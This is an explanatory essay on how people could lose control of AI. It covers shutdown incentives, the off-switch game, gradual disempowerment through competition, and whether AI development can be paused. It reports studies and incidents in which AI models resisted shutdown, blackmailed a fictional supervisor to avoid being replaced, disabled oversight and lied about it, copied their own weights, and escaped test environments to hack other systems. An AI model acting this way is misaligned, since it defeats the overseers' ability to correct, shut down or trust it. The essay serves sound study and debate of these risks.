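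The argument that people could lose control of AI combines these ideas. A capable system selects actions that serve its goal, but its makers have specified the goal imperfectly. Staying switched on and gaining resources serve most goals, including faulty ones, so the system tends to do both, and people may then be unable to correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from losing control of what people care about, such as a reliable food supply. Below, the term has the first meaning.

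The claim about imperfect goals has the best evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers. The evaluators rewarded persuasion by mistake. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. Both are cases of misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intended.

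### What evading the switch is worth

Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 1 and not finishing at 0, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.9. If it makes sure that nobody switches it off, and doing so lowers the value by *c*, its expected value is 1 − *c*, so it gains by preventing the shutdown whenever *c* is less than 0.1. The task could be winning at chess or, in an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, fetching coffee. The calculation holds even if, as Samuel had insisted, a machine has no will.

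An obvious fix is to give the agent some credit when someone switches it off. If the credit is 0.8, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, so the agent still gains by evading shutdown if doing so reduces its reward by less than 0.02. If the credit is 1.2, the agent does best by getting itself switched off at once. Only a credit of exactly 1 removes both incentives, and then the agent has no reason to keep its switch working.

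In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have many goals, possibly including respect for human wishes. In the example, an agent that counts disobedience as a loss of 0.3 would leave the switch alone, because evading shutdown would gain it only 0.1. This is a good objection to treating the instrumental argument as a proof. But respect for human wishes protects people only if it outweighs whatever the agent stands to gain. If the chance of shutdown rose to 50 per cent, evading it would be worth 0.5 and the same agent would disobey.

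Thorstad also points out that a catastrophe requires an agent that resists shutdown even when carrying on would be catastrophic. An agent with any serious concern for people would have a lot to lose from such an outcome. He compares such an agent to his dog, which does not always do what he wants but will not eat him. However, dogs have lived with people for thousands of years, and breeders have removed many of the dangerous ones, whereas an AI system's concern for people depends on how well its training works.

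Researchers disagree about how far training carries over to new situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed in 2023 that agents would probably avoid shutdown in certain unfamiliar situations, if every goal that fits their training is equally likely. Thorstad rejects that assumption, arguing that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. He is right about that example, but the agent that ignored the moved coin had also seemed to learn what it was trained to do.

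An older objection is that a chess program cannot resist being shut down, because it considers only chess moves. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argued that a program's goals mean nothing outside the options its designers have defined. This objection fully holds for an ordinary chess program, but it is weak for present-day AI agents, which write and run their own programs and may be able to change the file that shuts them down.

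### A machine that is unsure of its goal

Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, examines when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off. The agent in the paper aims to do what is best for a particular person but is uncertain what that is.

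Suppose the agent is considering an act that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the person. If it acts alone, its expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If it switches itself off, it also gets 0. But if it proposes the act and waits, and the person knows the correct value, the person will allow the act when it is worth +1 and veto it when it is worth −1. The expected value is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The agent therefore does better by deferring, and disabling its off switch would lower its expected value.

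The result weakens if people make mistakes. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the act is good, where *p* is at least one half, and let *e* be the chance that the person decides wrongly. Acting alone is worth 2*p* − 1, and deferring is worth *p* − *e*. Deferring is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, if the person is wrong less often than the agent would be. An agent that is 95 per cent sure should defer to someone who errs 2 per cent of the time, but not to someone who errs 10 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not let the toddler switch it off.

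Russell made this uncertainty the basis of a general approach to AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In theory, it is the most promising reply to Omohundro, because the agent has its own reason to keep the switch working. But that reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident, and its confidence can be mistaken. Designers would also have to give the agent the goal of serving people, which they have not yet learned to do reliably.

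In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) goes further and argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. One of his arguments is that no machine can completely obey the order "Disobey me". This is true, but no employee could obey it either, and employers still have enough control over their employees. The argument shows that perfect obedience is impossible, but it leaves open whether people can keep enough control over AI to prevent a disaster.

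### An artefact that selects actions

These arguments differ from the older fear in what people are supposed to lose control of. Ellul's technique was a whole civilisation's methods, and Galbraith's technostructure was thousands of employees. In both cases people carried out every step. An AI agent is a particular artefact that selects many of the steps itself. When someone asks it to fix a program, it chooses which files to open and which commands to run, perhaps hundreds of them, without anyone approving each one.

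Melman's objection that people are captives only of other people is still partly right, because managers choose to build the agent and decide what to connect it to, and they are responsible for both. But if the agent then does something that neither its makers nor its user wanted, the action can't be explained by saying that someone was secretly directing it.

Researchers can also run experiments on an artefact such as an AI model that they could not run on a civilisation. Anyone with access to the model can put it in the same situation a thousand times and change one sentence of its instructions, whereas nobody could rerun the industrialisation of Japan with one law changed.

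### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American research group, tested whether AI models resist being shut down. Thorstad regards their 2026 paper as the most comprehensive study of the subject. By his account, the researchers gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems and, partway through, told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in between 88 and 95 per cent of runs.

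The researchers had not yet told the models to allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the instruction said that compliance mattered even if it interrupted the task, and fell to 2 per cent when the instruction was to take priority over all others.

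Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar test of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter measure that counted any delay as a failure. The model complied at once in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. A warning that it should allow a shutdown raised this to 84 per cent. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown came before the mathematics and explained how to comply, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied when they said they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each.

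The team concluded that the models had received ambiguous instructions, and that the test gave little evidence of a wish to survive. When the team asked for shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, it again always complied. A reader commented on the post that the instrumental argument predicts this result. In the worked example, too, an agent that has finished its task gains nothing by evading the switch.

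The reader's reply is correct, but it makes the finding less alarming. The models resisted when shutdown would interrupt a task they had been given, and a clear instruction was enough to stop the resistance. The reader doubted that such instructions would keep working as developers train models on longer tasks, since nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. The finding comes from a short mathematics test, which cannot settle whether the instructions would keep working.

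A perfect score in 1,000 runs also does not rule out rare failures. A model that resisted one in every 10,000 shutdowns would have about a 90 per cent chance of showing no failure in 1,000 runs. If people shut it down a million times a day, it would resist about a hundred times.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic, another AI company, reported in 2025 that it had given its model Claude Opus 4 access to fictional company emails. The emails showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Aengus Lynch and colleagues then tried versions of the scenario on sixteen models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs.

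Critics call such tests contrived, and this one was. The researchers supplied a secret, a deadline and very few other ways for the model to protect its goal, so the figure of 96 per cent does not measure how often a model in an ordinary office would blackmail anyone. They wanted to find out what a model might do at all, and the test showed that safety training had not ruled out blackmail.

Another criticism is that the models were playing a role. They learn from human writing, including many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. An email about an affair is an obvious cue for a blackmail plot, and a model might simply continue the story. Google DeepMind's team found some support for a related worry. In a third of the runs in which Gemini did not comply at once, its written reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The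 share was 89 per cent among the failures that occurred despite a warning.

Lynch and colleagues checked whether Claude Opus 4 was only playing along with a fiction by asking it to consider whether its situation was real before it acted. It blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. If it had only been playing along, it would probably have blackmailed more often when it stated that it was in a test. The check is not conclusive, because a model's statement that a scene is real can be part of the role.

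Whether a model has a goal or is playing a role makes no difference to the person it threatens, but it matters a great deal for predicting the model's behavior. A system with a stable goal would resist shutdown wherever shutdown threatened that goal, while a system playing a role would resist mainly in situations that resembled a familiar story. Small changes in wording have large effects on behavior, which fits role-play or confusion about instructions better than a stable goal.

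### What the reviews concluded

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found early signs of the abilities required for loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. One had copied to new servers what researchers presented as its own code and weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. But models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves in the real world, such as passing identity checks to rent computers. Agents also lost track of long tasks.

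That last finding was soon out of date. The length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and by the end of 2026 they often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The experts still disagree about the future. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the abilities needed to cause it or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

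In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. Three team members separately judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the overall case for loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability.

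No study in the review by Uuk and colleagues scored highly on whether its findings would hold in real use. They point out that this may be impossible to fix for the most dangerous abilities, since a fully realistic test of whether a system can escape would have to let it try. The review covered systems only up to mid-2025 and left out the slower ways people hand decisions over to AI, which other writers call gradual disempowerment.

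The two reviews differ on whether models know when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Uuk and colleagues rated the wider property of situational awareness "weakly implausible", because the study with the strongest methods found evidence against it. Two other studies found evidence for it, but could not rule out that the models were answering questions about themselves from memorised text. Both reviews can be right, because recognising a test requires much less of a model than understanding its own situation. But a model's ability to recognise a safety test is enough to make the test unreliable.

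### Agents that left their test environments

Later in 2026, some of the evidence came from real incidents rather than invented emails. In December, Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. A test environment is supposed to be a closed set of computers where an agent can do no harm. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI also described a research model that had gained limited internet access, which led the company to pause some of its work.

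These cases are much stronger evidence than the blackmail test that agents can act outside their developers' limits, but they are weaker evidence about agents' goals. An agent whose task is to break into a practice computer might attack a different computer because that helps with the task, or because it has no accurate record of where the exercise ends. It need not have the goal of escaping from people, and Omohundro's chess robot did not have that goal either.

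### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of AI as a potential superintelligence. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations needed time to adapt. They also separate intelligence from power, arguing that a very clever system can do little damage if people limit what it can reach. They would therefore put less effort into perfecting the system's goals and more into ordinary safeguards, such as restricted access, monitoring and backup systems.

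Critics of the argument about faulty goals think it ignores how companies adopt technology. A company would not trust a system with important work until the system had done less important jobs reliably. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its owner would switch it off and the manufacturer would redesign it.

This is a convincing answer to the story of a machine that takes every order literally, but it is less convincing if a system behaves well on small jobs and badly on large ones. Bostrom had warned that an agent might cooperate only as long as cooperation served its goal, so its good record would be weak evidence of how it would act with more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to also help people detect it. They may be right, but deception is harder to detect if models can recognise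 when they are being tested.

The escapes of 2026 provide some evidence for each side. The agents were still in testing, and their developers found out what had happened, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the agents reached other systems before anyone had decided to trust them with access, so the restrictions failed at the stage when they should have been easiest to enforce. Companies can tighten the restrictions, but an agent that cannot reach email, files or the internet is much less useful to customers.

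## Loss of control through competition and dependence

A company that restricts what its AI agents can reach may lose customers to one that doesn't. This pressure could cause people to lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which companies, governments and private individuals hand work and decisions to AI because it is better or cheaper, until people can no longer steer the economy, the culture or the state, even though no machine has rebelled. "Loss of control" here has its wider meaning, the loss of power over outcomes people care about.

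### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions cannot run without human labour and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy or a state without it.

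Their example from the economy is coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. If AI could do nearly all the remaining work, most wages would disappear, and companies would produce less for households and more for whoever still had money to spend. In the milder version, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In the harsher version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

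Culture depends on people too, because beliefs and customs have always needed people to carry them. A sect that forbids eating, for example, soon loses the members who would spread its beliefs. Once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread without healthy people to carry it. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Journalists and users wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of instructions could then make other companies' models behave the same way. The example is weak because Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating.

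Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing conscripts had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its citizens with machines would have much less reason to please those citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and can therefore pay less attention to its citizens.

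Oil money does not always have this effect. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because its parliament and courts were well established before the oil arrived. But Norwegians still pay taxes and staff the ministries, so we can't learn from Norway what happens when a government hardly needs its people.

Kulveit and colleagues expect failures in the economy, culture and the state to make one another worse. If wages disappear, the obvious remedy is for the government to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for their living when it no longer depended on them for taxes. Companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to weaken the rules that slow automation, as tobacco companies did for decades to protect cigarettes. But many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway,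 so one failing institution can damage others without necessarily making them fail.

### Two firms and a human check

Competition might lead people to keep handing decisions to AI even if they disliked the result. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this process "erosion of control". It describes a company that first lets AI write emails, then run projects, and finally manage whole supply chains. Business then moves too fast for people to follow, so managers need more AI to keep up. Employees lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down the power grid. Armies face the same pressure, since one without AI could not match one that had it.

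This can happen even when nobody wants it. Suppose two lenders use AI to approve loans and pay staff to review the decisions, and each lender earns 10. A lender that drops the review can approve loans faster and take business worth 4 from a rival that still reviews, but it loses 2 to unchecked mistakes.

| | Second lender keeps review | Second lender drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **First lender keeps review** | 10 each | First 6, second 12 |
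| **First lender drops review** | First 12, second 6 | 8 each |

If the second lender keeps its review, the first earns 12 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping it. If the second drops its review, the first earns 8 by dropping its own and 6 by keeping it. Each lender therefore earns 2 more by dropping its review, whatever the other does. Both drop their reviews and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

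Now suppose a regulator fines any lender 3 for dropping the review. Dropping it then earns 9 instead of 12 if the rival keeps its review, and 5 instead of 8 if the rival doesn't. Keeping it still earns 10 and 6 respectively, so both lenders keep it. Any fine above 2 would work if the regulator caught every offender. With a fine of 3, the regulator has to catch more than two-thirds of them.

The fine must also apply to both lenders. If the second lender is in a country without the fine, it drops its review and earns 12, while the first keeps its review and earns 6. The first lender's government then has a reason to abolish the fine. Dafoe thought competition limits countries' choices in this way. Kulveit and colleagues likewise warn that if only some countries limit AI, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence.

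Real firms can cooperate more easily than this example suggests, because they compete year after year. A lender that drops its review gains 2 in the first year, but if its rival then permanently drops its own, the lender earns 2 less in every later year than if both had kept their reviews. Two patient lenders might therefore keep their reviews without any law. Fifty lenders would find this much harder, especially if they could not tell whether their rivals' reviewers were checking anything.

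A company can also keep its review in name only. In May 2026 Starbucks in South Korea advertised a "Tank Day" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had reportedly produced. Chin and colleagues report that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process and that some signed without opening the attachments. Somebody reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval. A law that only required human review would have done little to prevent this.

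The two lenders would welcome the fine because it leaves them both better off. If AI made better decisions without reviewers, they would oppose the fine, since both would earn more by dropping the review. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe resembles this second case. The firms benefit, the loss of influence falls mostly on people outside them, and the firms have a strong incentive to lobby against the rule.

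### What it takes to be in control

Chin and colleagues complain that writers on loss of control rarely define control. Their own definition is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be things that will happen anyway, such as the sunrise.

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control, using a delivery company as an example. The company must be able to set and change its goals, for example by sending parcels another way when bad weather closes a road. It needs a working "control loop" to find out that the road is closed, decide what to do and do it. It also needs enough capacity, such as spare lorries, to deal with whatever gets in its way. They call this "requisite variety", a term from the cybernetician Ross Ashby. Finally, the goals of the people and machines it relies on must fit its own goals well enough. The drivers have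 to want the parcels to arrive, but the company doesn't need to control how each of them steers.

Under this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, judges who receive large amounts of fake evidence generated by AI may become unable to find out the truth, even though no AI system is running the court.

AI can also reduce what people can do by themselves. Chin and colleagues cite three randomised trials in which researchers gave participants an AI assistant and later withdrew it without warning. In a test on fractions, these participants solved 57 per cent of the problems without the assistant, while people who had never had it solved 73 per cent. The trials did not test whether the effect lasts for years. Losing a skill is also often harmless. Few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, for example, but matches let them light one more easily.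 The loss matters more if people need the skill to judge whether the assistant is right.

Chin and colleagues also claim that people were losing control long before advanced AI, such as when people miss trains, companies damage goods or governments lose elections. This is true by their definition, but the definition is very broad, since a missed train and the end of human influence both count as losses of control. The election example also shows why it matters whose control we mean, because when a government loses an election, the voters have used their control over it.

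*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch authorities used AI to flag benefit claims as high-risk, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The families lost a great deal of control over their lives, but the case falls far short of permanent disempowerment because other people could still investigate, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

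### Workers' share of income

A fall in workers' share of income would be one early sign that the economy was starting to depend less on human labour. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of American gross domestic income. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

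The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the share differently and gets a higher figure, but that figure also fell to a record low. It dropped from 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.9 per cent in the second, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). Small changes in this figure mean little, because the bureau revises its estimates. It had originally put the first quarter at 54.1 per cent, the number in Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*, and the revision was half as large as the fall that followed.

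Most of the long decline in workers' share cannot be due to advanced AI. The share fell from about 58 per cent in 1970 to 49.6 per cent now, and the fall accelerated in the 2000s, before advanced AI existed. By then, unions had become weaker and companies had moved factories abroad. AI may be adding to the decline now, but these figures don't isolate its effect from those of other causes.

Income figures don't measure influence directly. A pensioner who lives on dividends earns no wages but can vote, sue and complain to a newspaper. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. This would be much better evidence, but companies would have to agree on what counts as a decision and then disclose the numbers.

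### How much people delegate to AI

Anthropic's *Economic Index*, which measures how people use the AI company's Claude models, reported in September 2025 that the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task had risen from 27 to 39 per cent. By November the trend had partly reversed. Anthropic found that people worked together with Claude in 52 per cent of conversations on its website and app, and handed over the work in 45 per cent.

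Businesses that build Claude into their own software mostly use it to automate tasks. Even among these businesses, automation fell sharply by February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*, though part of the drop reflected how Anthropic classified the work.

These figures do not show a steady shift towards delegation, but they could easily miss one because they cover only one company's products and count every conversation equally, whether it is about a birthday poem or a hiring decision. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside users' sessions. The survey in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would let an AI agent do in imaginary situations, and they might answer differently after a real agent had made a mistake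 on their behalf.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that AI was weakening users' judgement. Two of the four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers assessed the risk that users would form false beliefs, hand their moral judgements to the model or act against their own values. The most common severe risk, forming false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Risks were more common when people discussed relationships. Some users asked for word-for-word messages to send to a romantic partner, and a few later regretted sending what the model wrote, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

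Users gave the conversations with moderate or severe risks more approval than average. Companies use people's approval to train their models, and a company that discouraged dependence might lose customers to one that encouraged it. Conversations with these risks also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the data came from users who chose to send feedback, and the mix of those users may have changed. The study measured what might happen to one person in one conversation, so it could not show whether people were losing influence over companies or governments.

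### Owners, voters and strikers

*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers a future in which companies formed for AI agents control much of the economy. It predicts that humans would still be able to vote and regulate AI, and suggests that governments could redistribute income to people who lose their jobs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues, however, that people could keep their votes but lose actual power to systems that no longer depended on them.

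Whether relying on AI means losing control depends on whether a vote still changes anything. A parliament can let AI draft every bill and remain in control, as long as it can reject a bill and get the one it wants. It loses control if its members cannot tell whether a bill does what they asked for, like the president of Galbraith's toaster company, who signed decisions he could not judge.

Ownership may not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This is good evidence that owning the old sources of wealth is not enough to keep power, but weaker evidence about people who own shares in AI companies, because they would own the new source. Most people, however, own few shares of any kind.

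In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) finds Kulveit and colleagues' scenario too passive. He calls it technologically deterministic because it treats technology as advancing largely by its own logic and overpowering society. He objects that they include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out most of what might slow the process, such as protest, new political movements and differences between American, European and Chinese institutions.

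Competition does not always push people out of work, because customers can leave a company whose machines do a bad job. The payments company Klarna, for example, said that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for people. But the service became much worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to hire people again. This feedback protects workers only while they are better than AI at part of the work.

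Jedlička also points to strikes, including the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which won limits on how studios could use AI. The writers were far from passive, which supports his argument. But the strike worked because studios needed writers to make their programmes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of dependence. The Luddites had less leverage because mill owners could find other people to run the machines. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers who want limits on AI should demand them while employers still need their work.

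Jedlička's criticism is strongest against the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent, because countries with different laws and traditions will probably use AI differently. But Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that everyone will do nothing. They propose taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight, though they doubt that these measures will last long under competition. Jedlička himself warns that a serious conflict could break out between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced.

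The scenario might also be ordinary inequality described as a loss of human control. If the profits from AI go to a few thousand shareholders, humans still control the economy, and Melman would say that everyone else is captive "only of other men". American figures fit this description, since workers' share of income has fallen while corporate profits have set records. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the owners may lose control too, because AI systems will do too much work, too quickly, for anyone to supervise.

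An owner who replaces workers with AI is still in control if he can reverse the decision. Klarna's chief executive was still in control, because when he decided he wanted people back, the company set about hiring them. An owner who gave the same order and learned that nobody knew how to run the business without AI would have lost control, however rich he was. The difference matters for policy because taxing the profits would help displaced workers in both cases but would not restore anyone's ability to run the business.

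## Whether AI development can be stopped

People who fear losing their influence to AI might prefer that nobody build systems able to replace them. *The future of AI is already written* (2025), an essay by the American start-up Mechanize, argued that they do not have that option because the course of civilisation had "already been fixed" by physical limits and economic incentives. Heidegger had said in 1955 that technological advance "can never be stopped", but unlike Mechanize he gave no argument for it. Mechanize's argument was partly tested in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies asked for slower progress.

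"Stopping AI" can mean cancelling one project, halting work at one company, banning AI development in one country or ending it worldwide. A manager can quickly cancel a project, but nobody has the authority to end AI development worldwide.

### The case that the course is fixed

Mechanize compared humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" rather than a ship's captain. It argued that physics and earlier inventions determine what people can invent next, which is why several inventors often arrive at the same device, and that profit determines what people adopt. By this reasoning, an AI agent that can do an accountant's whole job is worth more than a program that helps the accountant, so somebody will build the agent. A company that refuses will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that forbids it will fall behind its rivals. Mechanize concluded that people can choose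 only whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

The point about competition is the strongest. A developer that slows down alone can lose customers and researchers to its rivals, much as a lender that keeps human review can lose business to one that doesn't.

Simultaneous invention is weaker evidence that AI development can't be stopped. Anyone with a workshop could try to invent the telephone, but training a leading AI model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can afford. Stopping those few companies is easier than stopping many independent inventors, at least until the cost of training falls.

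The argument also does little to establish when AI systems will be built. Even if people will eventually build every profitable system that physics allows, it matters a great deal whether they do so in 2028 or 2048, because researchers could use the extra twenty years to learn how to control such systems.

In *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize, Keller identifies a second claim in the essay, that a highly automated world would by default be very good. Keller agrees that technology strongly shapes society, but objects that Mechanize spends only a paragraph and a half on this second claim and offers no evidence for it. This gap is serious because people who can't stop automation can still protect themselves from its harms, but they won't if someone has told them it will be good for them.

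Mechanize also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It builds simulated workplaces in which AI companies can train agents to do office jobs, and it aims to automate the whole economy. Its business benefits if customers think full automation is certain, and its founders deserve less blame if they are only hastening what would happen anyway. Weizenbaum had called this belief in inevitability a tranquilliser of the conscience. Mechanize's interest is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

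### A choice presented as a fact

Kate Devlin, who studies AI and society at King's College London, argued in October 2026 that talk of inevitability presents a choice as a fact. The American historian Leo Marx made a similar point in 2010. Schneider quotes his remark in *Shells and peripherals* that "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." Marx thought people had come to treat technology as having powers of its own, partly because this spared them difficult decisions. A blogger went further in *The inevitability fetish* and called the claim to inevitability the "fundamental ideological core" of AI.

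These critics are right that people make every decision involved. Somebody has to order the chips, pay for the electricity and start the training run. But many free choices can add up to a result that none of those people could have prevented, as the two lenders found. To refute Mechanize, a critic has to name someone who could choose differently and show that doing so would have a lasting effect.

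A contributor to the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, accepted that AI is already widely used, but argued that its meaning will depend on the uses people design. That could be true even if Mechanize is right about development. A government might be unable to stop a new model from being developed but still able to keep courts from using it.

People can also predict that AI will cause harm without believing that its development is inevitable. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* uses the American senator Bernie Sanders as an example in discussing technological determinism. In October 2025 Sanders released a video called "AI could wipe out the working class". He has since proposed a bill to ban AI that exceeds human capabilities, which suggests he thinks such AI can be prevented.

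### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI showed in 2026 that a company can stop some of its own work. In July its agents had left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next major model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Agents develop much of their skill through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks successfully. The company used the two weeks to strengthen its closed test environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, along with much of the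 other work on Astra, while smaller training runs went ahead.

The new monitoring also slowed the company after the pause. OpenAI estimated that monitoring an activity took about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity itself. If a company with a fixed number of chips monitored everything, it would have about 83 per cent of them (100 ÷ 1.2) left for the work being monitored.

The September pause was broader. On 20 September, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these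 flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the training now runs without internet access.

During the September pause OpenAI also delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company worried about unauthorised behaviour. By November the public could use a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

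OpenAI's managers had the power to do all this without anyone's permission, and they have since made it easier to do again. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The pauses show that a company in a race can stop, but they lasted only about 25 days in total. Even if OpenAI had made no progress on those days, working 10 per cent faster on the other 340 days of the year would have more than made up the loss, since 340 times 1.1 is 374. OpenAI also benefited from the delay, because its agents found flaws that could have caused another incident. It is much less clear whether OpenAI could stop for two years while its rivals continued. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their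 work, but neither was stopping.

### Amodei's plan

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry slow down (Amodei 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of more capable agents that behaved like OpenAI's in July could take over the entire internet.

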